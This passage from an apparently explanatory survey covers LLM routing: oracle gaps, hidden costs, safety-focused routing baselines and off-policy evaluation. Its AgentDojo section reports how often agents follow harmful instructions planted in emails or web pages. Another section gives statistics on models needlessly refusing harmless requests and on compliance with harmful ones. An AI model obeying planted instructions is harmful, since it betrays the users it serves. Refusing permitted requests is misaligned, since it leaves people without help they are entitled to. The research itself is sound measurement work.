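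Lai and colleagues' remedy, *EquiRouter*, learns to rank models. If one model's recorded answer is clearly better, the training pair puts that model first. If two answers are equally good, the pair puts the cheaper model first. For each pair the training minimises

log(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))),

where sᵢ is the score of the model that should rank higher and sⱼ the other's. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with price breaking the ties. The operator can give the pairs decided by price a different weight from those decided by quality, and the router also learns to predict each model's quality directly.

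The table shows the cost of matching the strongest model's quality with each router, as a share of the cost of sending every request to that model. MMR-Bench includes images, MixInstruct has a continuous quality score, and RouterEval has a much larger pool of models.

| Benchmark | Requests with equally good models at different prices | EquiRouter | EquiRouter without the price tie-break | Best other router |
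|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 94.7% | 0.891 | 0.893 | 0.975 |
| MMR-Bench | 93.2% | 0.878 | 0.888 | 0.990 |
| MixInstruct | 14.2% | 0.952 | 0.967 | 0.965 |
| RouterEval | 97.0% | 0.778 | 0.788 | 0.872 |

EquiRouter saves between 5% and 22% and beats every other router on this measure. Many of the others didn't match the strongest model at any price. The tie-break, which addresses the diagnosed cause most directly, accounts for only 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points of the saving. The rest comes from learning rankings and from a better way of combining the features of requests and models.

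An operator can also reduce the problem by subtracting a weighted cost from each model's predicted quality when routing a request, as in the rule q̂ − λĉ. The router would then choose the expensive model only if its lead of 0.04 exceeded its weighted extra cost. However, routers trained on scores that already had the cost subtracted never matched the strongest model on any of the four benchmarks.

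Routers can also learn to send almost every request to one cheap model. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), the smallest model was the correct choice for 79.3% of the test requests. Three versions of a router learned to choose it almost every time, so they matched that 79.3% without distinguishing between requests. Removing some of the input features changed nothing. On those requests, the router scored 78.7%, not far below the oracle's 86.6%, but on medical exam questions it scored 39.2% when about 83% was possible.

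Using a language model as the router doesn't necessarily help. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave GPT-5-mini each question along with a summary of every model's strengths. It picked the same model every time, the one that does best when a single model answers all the questions.

### Why the oracle stays out of reach

*The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and found that most of them reached about the same accuracy, far below the oracle's. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, reports that the top five methods in that comparison were on average only 0.22 percentage points apart, and that the best one trailed the oracle by 10 to 30 points. More training data and larger text encoders helped a little.

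One explanation is that these routers, unlike cascades, choose a model before any model has tried the request. *The Routing Plateau* therefore suggests giving the routers part of a model's answer, or its confidence after a first try.

A second explanation is that much of the gap was impossible for any router to close. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) points out that an oracle's lead proves only that the pool contains the right answers, not that any rule could find them in advance. One router's failure doesn't prove that no rule could, though, since another might use better information.

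#### Chance

Suppose two models each have a 50% chance of answering any given request correctly, independently of each other. A benchmark records one answer from each. Both are wrong on a quarter of the requests, so the oracle scores 75%. No router can average more than 50%, because both models are equally likely to be right on every request. The 25-point gap is entirely luck, which the oracle can use because it picks after the answers are graded.

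Larger pools make this worse. If twenty models guess at random on a question with four options, the chance that at least one is right is 99.7%, and the oracle's score counts any such lucky guess as a correct answer. A cascade with a good judge could select some of these lucky answers, but a router cannot.

Running every model twice helps separate skill from luck. The researcher uses the first set of answers to pick the best model for each request, then scores that pick on the second set. In the example with two models, the pick scores 50% on the second set and the whole gap disappears. If one model really is better on certain requests, some of its lead will remain.

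*VidRouteBench* (2026) measured the oracle's lead for models that generate video. The lead was 0.426 on the benchmark's quality scale when the same outputs were used to pick the best model and to score it. It fell to 0.199 when the picks were scored on fresh outputs, so 47% of the lead was reproducible. The true share may be somewhat higher, because a single output is an unreliable guide to which model is best. A trained router gained 0.188, compared with 0.010 for one trained on shuffled labels.

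That result may not hold for text. The same analysis, applied to twelve commercial language models, found almost no predictable differences in what they were good at. The video pool included cheap and expensive settings, and some prompts lose much less quality than others on a cheap setting, so a router can learn which prompts to send there.

*Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) studied models given different additional training. After light training, chance could reproduce much of the oracle's apparent lead, and no router measurably beat its single-model baseline. Heavier training on different datasets produced real specialists. Routers then showed some gain, but only under scoring standards where the specialists clearly differed.

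The labels routers learn from are noisy for the same reason, and *Label Uncertainty in LLM Routing* shows that rewording a request can also make them less reliable. Some noise remains even when the models are made as predictable as possible. Lee ran 14 models twice on 294 questions, with random sampling turned off and the same seed, and 5.37% of the scores changed between runs.

#### The type of task

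Lee's questions covered seven kinds of task in Korean, English and Hindi, with 14 questions for each combination of task and language. Lee asked how much of the oracle's lead a fixed lookup table could recover by assigning one model to each kind of task. The table below counts questions that the best fixed model got wrong and another model got right.

| | Answer must be correct in both runs | First run only |
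|---|---|---|
| All such questions | 29 | 31 |
| Recovered with one model per kind of task | 21 | 19 |
| Also recovered by choosing separately for each language | 2 | 3 |
| Left over | 6 | 9 |

By this count, task type explains 72% of the gap when answers must be right twice, and 61% on a single run. The version of the table that Lee adopted answered 262 questions correctly for $3.33, while the best fixed model answered 245 for $7.69. Using the table requires a way to recognise the type of task, but not a trained router. Many operators already know the task type, because a request from a coding tool, for example, is usually about code.

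These shares are probably too high. Lee used the same 294 questions to choose the models for the table and to score it. With 14 models and only 42 questions per kind of task, the top-scoring model will often have been lucky. A model that is right 85% of the time would typically score two or three questions above or below its true average, and choosing the luckiest of several similar models seven times could account for a good part of the 21. Requiring two correct runs removes the variation between runs, but not the luck of which questions were in the test. Each kind of task also came from a single dataset, so the table may partly reflect the quirks of those datasets.

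Other work supports the general conclusion. Li and colleagues calculated the score of an oracle that assigns one model to each whole dataset, and the leading routers scored close to the oracle. The routers seem to have learned mainly to tell mathematics from code, as Kassem and colleagues' experiments with added keywords also suggested.

The remaining gap is concentrated in hard requests. In Li and colleagues' pool of 20 small models, at most three models were right on 410 of the test questions, or 11.9%. Two leading routers scored about 24% on those questions. A random choice would have scored at most 15%, so the routers did find some of the specialists. But each model has only one recorded answer per question, so we can't tell how many of the correct answers given by only one model came from a specialist and how many were lucky.

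#### Requests that every model fails

No choice of model can help with a request that defeats the whole pool. Chen calls the share of such requests β. Any method that returns one of the models' answers, whether it is a router, a cascade or a vote, can be right on at most 1 − β of requests. The oracle reaches that limit, so

largest possible gain = (share the best fixed model gets wrong) − β.

If the best single model fails on 15% of requests, and every model fails on 5%, routing can raise the success rate by at most 10 percentage points over always using the best model. An operator can estimate both shares from a graded sample of requests before building a router, and can drop the project if even the most favourable estimate of the gain wouldn't cover the router's cost.

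Chen shows that in a pool of three or more models, β cannot be calculated from how strongly each pair's errors are correlated, although people often judge pools this way. For example, two pools of three models could each face the same four equally common requests. In the first pool, all three models get the first request right, and a different pair fails on each of the others. In the second, all three fail on the first request, and a different single model fails on each of the others. In both pools, every model is wrong half the time and any two models fail together on a quarter of requests, but the oracle scores 100% with the first pool and 75% with the second.

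Chen's measurements of β have held up less well than the argument. The June 2026 paper reported that all 67 models in one pool failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, and that the oracle led the best model by 11.2 points. On a later web page, *CO · FAILURE*, Chen attributes those joint failures to grading errors. After an audit, each problem in that set had been solved by at least one model, and the same was true of Chen's other mathematics, science and programming tests. The page puts the oracle's lead at 1.2 points, though given the sample size the gain could be as large as 4.8. If some model solves each problem, the oracle scores 100%, so the best single model must score nearly 99%.

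The correction therefore removed about nine tenths of the lead reported in June. A faulty answer key makes every model look wrong, and a grader that misreads some models' answers creates differences that no router could exploit. Errors can also hide a real gap. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, the gap on one exam was 13 points larger when answers were checked by exact match instead of by a judging model.

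### Costs that the price per call leaves out

List prices can be misleading because operators also pay for the *thinking tokens* that reasoning models produce before answering. In the *Auto Routing Benchmark* by LiteLLM, a company that makes routing software, a mid-priced Gemini model cost a quarter as much per output token as the flagship. But it used 981,308 thinking tokens to the flagship's 581,883, so it was only 2.7 times cheaper overall. The smallest model used none and was 37 times cheaper, although its list price suggested 8 times. A router that relied on list prices would have overestimated the savings from the mid-priced model.

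Running the router usually costs little, as it did for Ong and colleagues. Using a language model that reads each request and writes out its choice will cost more, particularly on long requests.

Delay varies more than price. Li and colleagues estimated that, of two models with similar accuracy and cost, one took 262 seconds and the other 32 on the same set of agent tasks. They knew of no router designed to balance accuracy, cost and speed. Arena's Max, announced a month later, takes speed into account.

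*Lost reuse of cached text* can make switching models more expensive in a long conversation. A provider can store the text a model has already processed and charge less for reading it again, but a different model has to read everything from the beginning. In August 2026, Lee recorded prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5, and $2 and $10 for Claude Sonnet 5. If stored text costs a tenth of the normal input price, and a conversation of 20,000 tokens needs another answer of 500, staying with Opus costs 2.25 cents and switching to Sonnet costs 4.5 cents, although Sonnet's prices are 60% lower. The switch pays for itself only if the conversation continues for at least two more answers after this one.

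To avoid this, the router in LiteLLM's *auto router cost quality benchmark* keeps each conversation on the model it first chose. Even a one-line follow-up to a hard question then goes to the expensive model, so the operator gives up some of the saving from routing to keep the saving from stored text.

Rework can cancel the saving. *Budget-Aware Agentic Routing via Boundary-Guided Training* (2026) compared a large and a small model on agent tasks from three benchmarks. The small model often cost more than the large one because it took many steps before failing. The loss can be larger still when a person has to notice and fix a bad answer. Two minutes of that work at $30 an hour costs a dollar. Lee's table saved about 1.5 cents per question, so three extra bad answers in every 200 would have used up the saving. Lee's table gave fewer bad answers than the best fixed model, but a router that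 accepts slightly lower quality to save money might not save any overall.

*Upkeep* is a cost that recurs with every new model. Li and colleagues spent $2,772 on answers and grading for their 13 flagship models, or about $213 per model for some 12,400 questions. At a saving of 1.5 cents per request, testing one new model that thoroughly would pay for itself after about 14,000 requests. A busy service handles that many in minutes, while a small company's internal tool might need months. A shorter test like Jitkrittum and colleagues' would cost less.

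Prices also change. Eight of the 14 list prices Lee recorded had conditions or recent changes, such as introductory rates due to expire or surcharges for long inputs. A router that predicts quality and cost separately needs only the new price. EquiRouter learns from labels that depend on which model is cheaper, so it has to be retrained when the order of prices changes. Small savings are also hard to confirm. Lee ran the same models on the same questions twice, and the second run cost 3.8% less than the first.

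## Does sending each request to the model predicted to be safest reduce harm?

A router tuned for quality and cost can send dangerous requests to a model that complies with them, as two routers did in Kassem and colleagues' tests. An operator could instead make the router pick the model least likely to give a harmful answer. This keeps only the harm term from the rule of value minus price minus harm.

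Sending each request to the model predicted to be safest could reduce harm because models fail on different requests. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, studied the recorded answers of 44 models to 393 harmful requests from HELM Safety, a public benchmark. The average model gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests. The safest model gave harmful answers to 13 requests (3.3%), and at least one other model answered each of those 13 safely. An oracle that picks the safest recorded answer to each request would therefore give no harmful answers. In pools of two models drawn at random, the safer model gave harmful answers to 21.6% of requests on average, and the oracle to 15.7%.

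The oracle's perfect score is weak evidence that routing helps, because for nearly every request at least one of the 44 models refuses. Bhatti and Vaddina compared the real pool with an artificial one in which models differ only in how cautious they are and requests differ only in how hard they are to handle safely. In the artificial pool, the most cautious model is the best choice for every request, so routing can't improve on always using that model. Its models would still disagree about whether to refuse on 92–94% of requests, compared with about 94.5% for the real models. Real pools of two, three and five models also showed no more disagreement than their artificial counterparts.

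HarmBench, which tests models against many types of attack, provides better evidence of real differences. In its results, 18.5% of the variation in harm depended on the particular combination of model and attack, compared with about 6.5% expected by chance.

### Two baselines for one router

To test whether a router reduces harm, we have to compare it with a single model, and the result can depend on how we pick that model. Suppose an operator has two models and records of harmful requests about fraud and weapons. People then start sending requests about a new subject, malicious software.

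| Invented case | Harmful answers, past requests | Harmful answers, new subject |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 30% |
| Model B | 20% | 12% |

The operator can choose a model only from past results, so the deployable baseline is model A, which does harm on 30% of the new requests. The hindsight baseline is model B, which does harm on 12%. A router that sends a third of the new requests to A and the rest to B, with no skill in deciding which, does harm on 18%, which is 12 percentage points better than the deployable baseline and 6 points worse than the hindsight baseline.

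Choosing the baseline model after seeing the test results tends to make its harm rate look too low, even when nothing changes between past and future. Suppose two models each do harm on 10% of requests in the long run. In a test of 100 requests, one might score 8% and the other 12%. Over many such tests, the lower score would average about 8.3%, although choosing either model would give 10% in the long run.

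Shihab and colleagues prove the general result for accuracy in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*. Each model's score on a random sample equals its true accuracy on average, but the highest of several scores tends to be above that model's true accuracy. On average, the highest score is therefore at least as high as the true accuracy of the best model. Choosing the best fixed model on the test data thus tends to overstate its accuracy and understate the oracle's lead over it.

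Picking the best of several models also makes ordinary confidence intervals too narrow. Shihab and colleagues tested eight small models on four sets of questions. On one set of science questions, the oracle led the best fixed model by 9.7 points. The ordinary interval for that lead was 6.6 to 13.6 points, but an interval that accounted for picking the best of eight models was 1.6 to 18.1 points.

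Across the four sets, the oracle's lead over a model chosen in advance was between 9.7 and 30.7 points. The best router recovered only 7.5–14.4% of that lead, a gain of 1.4 to 2.6 points. The researchers also calculated intervals for the best of eleven policies, eight of which used one model for everything. All of these intervals started at zero, so the data do not show that even the best of those policies beats a fixed model. With only 200 to 300 questions in each set, the data don't rule out a useful gain either.

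Bhatti and Vaddina apply the argument to harm, where the lowest score wins. They call the difference between the two baselines the *selection cost* and split its average into two parts. One is luck in the test sample, as with the two equally safe models. The other is the harm that results from choosing the wrong model in advance, as in the invented case. For a pool of k models, n test requests and m training requests, they show that

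luck ≤ √(ln k / 2n) and wrong choice ≤ √(ln k / 2m) + 2Δ,

where Δ is the largest change in any model's harm rate between the training and test requests. With two models and 80 test requests, luck can account for at most 6.6 points, and four times as many requests would halve that limit. More data would not reduce 2Δ. In the invented case, model A's harm rate rises by 20 points, which no amount of evidence about fraud and weapons would have revealed.

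### Familiar and unfamiliar categories of harm

The 393 requests fall into seven categories. Bhatti and Vaddina divided the requests into five parts, keeping each category whole, and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four, so every test request came from a category absent from training. For each model, a simple predictor estimated the chance of a harmful answer from the words in the request, and the router picked the model with the lowest estimate. A tuned setting, explained below, controlled how much the individual request affected the choice.

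The table gives the percentage of requests that received a harmful answer. The first three rows are averages over 200 random pools.

| Models in pool | Hindsight baseline | Deployable baseline | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7 | 23.0 | 22.3 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 19.5 | 18.1 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 16.2 | 13.9 |
| 44 | 0.0 | 11.3 | 8.2 |

With two models, the router is 3.6 points worse than the hindsight baseline and 0.7 points better than the deployable one. It falls between the two baselines at every pool size. Routing therefore appears to increase harm when compared with the hindsight baseline, but to reduce it slightly when compared with the deployable one.

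The hindsight baseline in the table is especially strong because Bhatti and Vaddina picked it separately for each test part. In the full pool, every part had a model that did no harm on it, but no model was harmless on all 393 requests. When they picked one model for the whole test instead, the selection cost fell from 4.5–11.3 points to 2.2–8.4 points.

A repeat of the test divided the requests at random, so that training covered every category. The loss from selection was only 0.3 points with two models and 3.0 with 44. On average, the router beat even the hindsight baseline at every pool size, by 2.4 points with two models.

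The random division helped the router by letting it learn which models were weak on which categories. For example, if a model often reproduces copyrighted text, the router can learn from past copyright requests to avoid that model for new ones. The random division also made the safest model easier to identify. With two models, the one that looked safer in training was actually less safe in 6% of cases, by an average of 4 points. With categories held out, these figures were 21% and 20 points.

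Which result applies depends on the operator's traffic. The random division, where routing helped, is closer to a service that keeps receiving the same kinds of harmful request, while the other division is closer to one that needs protection against new kinds of misuse. People may also try to influence which model the router chooses, and neither test measures how well the router would resist such attempts.

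### Why the tuned router settles on one model

The small gain over the deployable baseline came almost entirely from choosing a different fixed model. The router gives model i the score

sᵢ(x) = λpᵢ(x) + (1 − λ)p̄ᵢ,

where pᵢ(x) is the predicted chance of a harmful answer to request x and p̄ᵢ is the average of that prediction over many requests. The router picks the lowest score. If λ is 1, only the prediction for the request counts, and if λ is 0, only the average does, so the same model gets every request.

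Suppose model A has an average predicted risk of 0.10 and model B 0.20, but on one request the predictions are 0.30 for A and 0.15 for B. With λ at 1, the router picks B. With λ at 0.2, the scores are 0.14 for A and 0.19 for B, so it picks A.

Bhatti and Vaddina chose λ using only the training data. When categories were held out, tuning set λ to zero almost every time, presumably because predictions for individual requests were too unreliable to follow. In a later run of the test, the tuned router used more than one model across a set of test requests in only 0.5% of two-model pools, and never in larger pools. When requests were divided at random, it did so in 59–100% of pools.

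A router that always picks one model can differ from the deployable baseline, because the router compares average predicted harm and the baseline compares recorded harm rates. In about nine out of ten two-model pools, both methods chose the same model for every test request. A rule that picked the model with the lowest average predicted harm achieved 98.2% of the router's gain with two models, and all of it with more than two.

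Here, this sort of collapse was a reasonable response to poor information. Other researchers have treated it as a fault in the router, which it often is when the aim is to save money. *Routeability Before Routing* describes a less drastic form, in which a router falls back to the best fixed model only on requests where its predictions are uncertain.

### Why a good predictor can make a poor router

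Researchers often measure such predictors by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the predictor assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen request that the model answered harmfully than to one it answered safely. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. Bhatti and Vaddina's predictors averaged 0.86 on familiar categories and 0.65 on new ones.

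A router has to compare two models on the same request, but AUROC measures how well predictions rank different requests to the same model. An invented example shows the difference.

| | Request 1: predicted risk | Request 1: actual answer | Request 2: predicted risk | Request 2: actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | harmful | 0.10 | safe |
| Model B | 0.40 | safe | 0.60 | harmful |

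Both predictors have a perfect AUROC of 1, since each gives its model's harmful answer a higher risk than its harmless one. However, model A has the lower predicted risk on both requests, so the router sends both to A and gets one harmful answer, while the oracle gets none. To avoid this, the predictions would have to be comparable between models as well as between requests.

Bhatti and Vaddina simulated predictions for pools of three models, keeping AUROC at 0.80 and changing only how widely the scores for harmful and safe answers were spread. Depending on the spread, the router ranged from 1.0 point better than the hindsight baseline to 5.5 points worse.

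The AUROC a router needs also depends on the baseline. With two models, an untuned router needed about 0.79 to match the deployable baseline and 0.90 to match the hindsight baseline. With all 44 models, it needed 0.68 to match the deployable baseline and could not beat the hindsight baseline at any AUROC, because that baseline did no harm. The largest text encoder in the study, with 8 billion parameters, raised AUROC on new categories to 0.69, just above 0.68. The researchers did not build a router with this encoder, so they have not shown that it would reduce harm.

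An operator can avoid these problems by measuring the harm from the router's choices and comparing it with the harm from a model chosen using the training data.

### How far the result generalises

*False Floors* is a preprint by two researchers at the company Quantiphi. They wrote down some of their tests and predictions in advance, but nobody outside the company time-stamped those records.

Two language models judged the recorded answers, and the main results count an answer as harmful if either judge labeled it harmful. The judges agreed on 82.8% of answers but disagreed about which of the 44 models was safest. In the full pool with categories held out, the selection cost was 11.3 points when either judge's label counted, 9.2 with only the Llama judge, and 1.2 with only the GPT judge, under which the router and the deployable baseline did equally well. The results varied less in two-model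 pools, where the selection cost was 3.0 to 4.3 points and the router beat the deployable baseline by 0.6 to 0.9 points.

The scoring rule can change which fixed model ranks first in accuracy tests too. In Lee's test of 14 models, Claude Fable and Claude Opus tied for first place on one run, and Opus led alone on the other. When Lee excluded answers that had hit the length limit on the first run, a Qwen model came first.

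In two-model pools, much of the difference in selection cost between new and familiar categories comes from copyright requests, which make up 100 of the 393 requests. Without them, the difference shrinks from 4.1 points to 1.1.

Bhatti and Vaddina then measured the selection cost in seven safety collections, including the original one. The table gives the results for two-model pools, in percentage points of harm. The "possible gain" is how much a perfect router would improve on the deployable baseline with groups held out. A group is a type of attack or a category of harm. The last column shows whether the 95% interval for the increase in selection cost lies entirely above zero.

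| Collection | Models | Selection cost, random division | Selection cost, groups held out | Possible gain | Clear increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, harmful requests | 44 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 8.0 | yes |
| SORRY-Bench | 43 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.9 | yes |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 87 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 4.3 | yes |
| HarmBench | 19 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 6.2 | no |
| HELM, XSTest | 44 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | no |
| HELM, SimpleSafetyTests | 44 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 | no |
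| XSTest, human labels | 5 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.2 | no |

The increase is clear in three of the seven collections. The HarmBench result also passed a second test that the researchers added later. The collections are not independent, because several share models or requests. In the last three, some models never did harm, which leaves little room for any difference.

The effect is large only in the first collection, where the selection loss is more than half of the possible gain. In HarmBench it is 3%, so the choice of baseline would rarely change a conclusion there. Bhatti and Vaddina had predicted a loss of at least 2 points for AIR-Bench but found 0.5. They could not explain why the loss varies so much.

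They also checked the benchmark by Li and colleagues, which picks its best fixed model in hindsight. With all 20 models in the data they used, choosing without hindsight gave the same model, even with whole datasets held out, so hindsight doesn't explain why the routers in that benchmark gained so little. Hindsight matters most when the ranking of models changes from one kind of request to another.

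### Agents that read untrusted text

AgentDojo is a benchmark that tests whether agents follow harmful instructions planted in the emails or web pages they read during ordinary tasks. Bhatti and Vaddina used its records to calculate how much any router could reduce harm if it chose a model before the agent started work.

Perfect routing would have reduced the rate of harm by one to two percentage points. In one comparison, five configurations (models with or without an added defence) each attempted the same 949 scenarios. The deployable baseline did harm in 2.3% of them. An oracle that picked the safest configuration for each request did harm in 0.5%, a reduction of 1.8 points.

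The main reason is that the test is nearly saturated. In a larger comparison of 28 configurations, the safest one, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did harm in only one of 478 scenarios (0.2%), so no router can improve much on it. A real router is also limited because it reads only the user's request, and the planted instruction appears later.

The result shows that routing is unnecessary when one available model is very safe. It provides little evidence about pools in which every model has serious weaknesses but different ones, where routing should help most. Bhatti and Vaddina found no agent test with such a pool and call this the main gap in their evidence.

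The researchers also removed the safest configurations from AgentDojo. The router then did 2.9 points less harm than the deployable baseline, but its agents completed 6.5 points fewer tasks. The researchers don't count this result in favour of routing, because they used the test results to choose which configurations to remove.

Defences reduced harm much more than routing could. For GPT-4o, the strongest defence reduced harm from 47.7% to 6.8% on the same type of attack. An operator choosing a model for an agent should therefore treat each combination of model and safeguard as a separate option in the pool.

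### The cost of refusing harmless requests

A router that chooses models only by predicted harm would send every request to a model that refuses everything, because that model does no harm. The safest of the 44 models in the HELM data showed a mild form of this problem. It refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate, which ranked it 37th from lowest to highest.

Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones that merely sound dangerous, and the median model refuses 10% of the harmless ones. A model with 1.62 times that refusal rate would refuse 620 more harmless requests. If switching to it also lowered the rate of harmful answers to the harmful requests from 4.3% to 3.3%, it would prevent 10 harmful answers, so the switch would be worthwhile only if one harmful answer is worse than 62 needless refusals.

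Safer models don't always make more needless refusals, though. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation between the rates of needless refusal and harmful compliance across 21 models (r = −0.03). Needless refusal rates ranged from 0.26% to 40.7%, and several models almost never complied with harmful requests. But the model with the 0.26% rate, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, complied with 29.7% of them.

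*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no overall link across 72 models between how often a model broke safety rules and how often it refused harmless instructions. Within the Claude and Gemini families, however, the versions that broke fewer rules tended to refuse more harmless instructions. The correlations were strong (−0.89 and −0.82), but each family had only seven models. An operator choosing among one developer's versions may therefore face a tradeoff that a wider pool would avoid.

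Low harm can also reflect low ability. On AgentDojo, three of the configurations in the safest quarter completed fewer tasks than the median. A router that compares models only on predicted harm can't distinguish a model that resists a planted instruction from one that isn't capable enough to carry it out.

The full rule, value minus price minus harm, handles these cases because a needless refusal or a failed task has no value to the user. To apply it, the operator must test each model on harmless requests as well as harmful ones. If one model does well on both, the operator can use it for every request and may not need a safety router.

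## How can a router be trained and tested when only the chosen answer was recorded?

A router benchmark stores every model's answer to every question, but a working service records only the chosen model's answer, because the other models never ran. Researchers call such records *bandit feedback*, after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine, because a gambler who pulls one lever doesn't learn what the others would have paid. ChatGPT's router, for example, learns partly from how users react to the model that answered.

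Running every model on every request would supply the missing answers, but *ParetoBandit* (2026) points out that this multiplies the cost by the number of models. Sometimes it isn't possible. A hospital may have no right to send a patient's question to a second company, and the correct answer to a question about current train delays may change before another model is run. The extra answers would also have no user feedback, because users never saw them.

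Collections of votes are incomplete in a similar way. According to *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026), the votes cover only a small part of the possible pairs of models, and which ones they cover depends on how the website chose the pairs.

### Inverse propensity scoring

Suppose an old router sent a random 20% of 1,000 requests to the strong model, which succeeded on 150 of those 200. To estimate how the strong model would have done on all 1,000, an operator counts each success five times, because each request had a one-in-five chance of going to that model. This gives 150 / 0.2 = 750 successes, or 75%.

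In this case the operator could simply have divided 150 by 200. The weighting matters when the chance of using the strong model varies with the request, as in the next example.

| Invented log | Requests | Chance of strong model | Strong model's successes | Weak model's successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 600 | 50% | 180 of 300 | 120 of 300 |
| Small talk | 400 | 10% | 36 of 40 | 306 of 360 |

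The strong model succeeded on 216 of its 340 requests (63.5%) and the weak model on 426 of its 660 (64.5%). The weak model looks slightly better overall because the old router gave it most of the easy requests, but it did worse on both kinds of request.

*Inverse propensity scoring* corrects for this by dividing each result by the probability of the choice that produced it. For a new router π, the estimate is

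V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ rᵢ · 1[π(xᵢ) = aᵢ] / p(aᵢ | xᵢ).

Here xᵢ is a request, aᵢ is the model that answered it, rᵢ is the result and p is the old router's probability of choosing that model. The bracket equals 1 if the new router would have made the same choice and 0 otherwise, so only matching records count. The formula gives a success rate of (180/0.5 + 36/0.1)/1,000 = 72% for using the strong model everywhere, and (180/0.5 + 306/0.9)/1,000 = 70% for a router that sends programs to the strong model and small talk to the weak one. The operator can therefore estimate, without running this router, that it would avoid 40% of the calls to the strong model and lower the success rate by 2 percentage points.

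#### Choices the old router never made

If the old router had sent all the small talk to the weak model, the log would not show how well the strong model handles small talk. The strong model's success rate on those 400 requests could be anything from 0 to 100%, so its overall rate could be anywhere from 36% to 76%. Applying the formula anyway would give 36%, which assumes that the strong model would have failed on all 400.

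Many routers always pick the model with the highest score, so their choices have a probability of 1 or 0 and their logs contain no comparable requests that went to another model. To reuse a log, an operator has to make the choices partly random beforehand and record the probabilities. Reusing logs is even harder for agents because, as *The Replay Gap* (2026) notes, their actions are free text, which an old model would almost never have produced word for word.

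Estimates from rare choices are noisy. If the strong model's true success rate is 75% and each of 1,000 requests has a 20% chance of reaching it, the estimate has a standard error of about 5.6 percentage points. If the chance is 1%, only about ten requests reach the strong model, each success counts as 100 successes, and the standard error is about 27 points. The estimate can exceed 100%.

### The doubly robust estimator

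An operator can also train a predictor on the log and average its predictions for the models that the new router would choose. This *direct method* avoids large weights. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) points out that the predictor is fitted without regard to the new router, so it may be accurate mainly for choices that the new router would not make.

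They combine the two methods in the *doubly robust* estimator:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ { q̂(xᵢ, π(xᵢ)) + 1[π(xᵢ) = aᵢ] · (rᵢ − q̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) / p̂(aᵢ | xᵢ) }.

The first term, q̂(xᵢ, π(xᵢ)), is the predicted result for the model that the new router would choose, and it is included for every request. The second term applies only where the old router chose the same model. It is the predictor's error (the recorded result minus the prediction) divided by p̂, the estimated probability of that choice.

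In the first example, suppose a crude predictor gives the strong model a 70% chance of success on every request. The 150 successes each exceed the prediction by 0.3 and the 50 failures each fall short by 0.7, so the errors add up to 45 − 35 = 10. Dividing by 0.2 and then by 1,000 gives a correction of 0.05. Adding this to the average prediction of 0.70 gives an estimate of 75%, the same as before. But its standard error is about 3.1 points instead of 5.6, because the large weights apply only to the errors.

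The estimator is unbiased if either the predictions or the probabilities are correct, provided the operator fits both on separate data. If neither is correct, the bias is the average of the product

Δ · δ, where Δ = q̂ − q and δ = 1 − p/p̂.

Suppose the predictions are 10 points too high, and the operator believes the old router used the strong model 25% of the time but the true figure was 20%. Then Δ is 0.1 and δ is 0.2, so the doubly robust estimate is 2 points too high. The direct method's estimate would be 10 points too high, and inverse propensity scoring's would be 15 points too low. For requests that the old router never sent to the model being evaluated, the correction is always zero, so the estimate is only as accurate as the prediction.

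Dudík and colleagues tested the three methods on nine classification datasets. For each case, they revealed only whether one randomly chosen label was right. On a dataset of printed letters, the typical error was 21.3 percentage points with the direct method, 4.9 with inverse propensity scoring and 3.0 with the doubly robust estimator. The doubly robust estimator was the most accurate, or tied for most accurate, on eight of the nine datasets. On the two smallest datasets, with 214 and 336 cases, the direct method was more accurate than inverse propensity scoring because, with so few records, noise caused more error than bias did.

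The estimates can also fill in the missing results in training data. Dudík and colleagues trained a classifier this way on a dataset of handwritten digits. It misclassified 9% of cases when trained with doubly robust estimates and 64% when trained with inverse propensity scores. *Causal LLM Routing* (2025) applies a related idea to language models. It estimates the results of the models that did not run, then trains a router to minimise the estimated loss compared with the best choice.

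#### When users choose the model

Weighting a log is harder if users picked the models themselves. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it and then rates its summaries highly. The reader's taste affects both the choice and the rating but isn't in the log, so the operator can't work out the right probabilities for the weights.

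Jin and Syrgkanis combine a small experiment that assigns models at random with a rerun of each model on stored requests. The experiment shows how people rate a given answer when their taste did not determine the choice of model, and the rerun shows what each model would have written. They prove that the two together are enough to recover each model's value if, among other conditions, a model's output depends only on its stored input and the experiment covers the kinds of answer to be scored. The large log serves only to reduce random error.

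They tested this on news summaries with simulated users and 2,000 log records. With 20 randomised ratings, recommendations based on the experiment alone lost 0.0170 points of quality compared with the best choice, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best method that also used the log lost 0.0128. With 200 randomised ratings, the experiment alone did slightly better, losing 0.0121 points against 0.0128. When Jin and Syrgkanis estimated each model's average value from small experiments alone, the doubly robust correction nearly doubled the typical error, from 0.084 to 0.161.

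### Reusing logged human preferences

The same weighting works for rankings. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) studies logs in which a language model produced an ordered list of answers and a person reordered them by preference. With two answers, this is an ordinary pairwise vote. The paper defines a model's value as the chance that the answer it lists first is the person's favourite.

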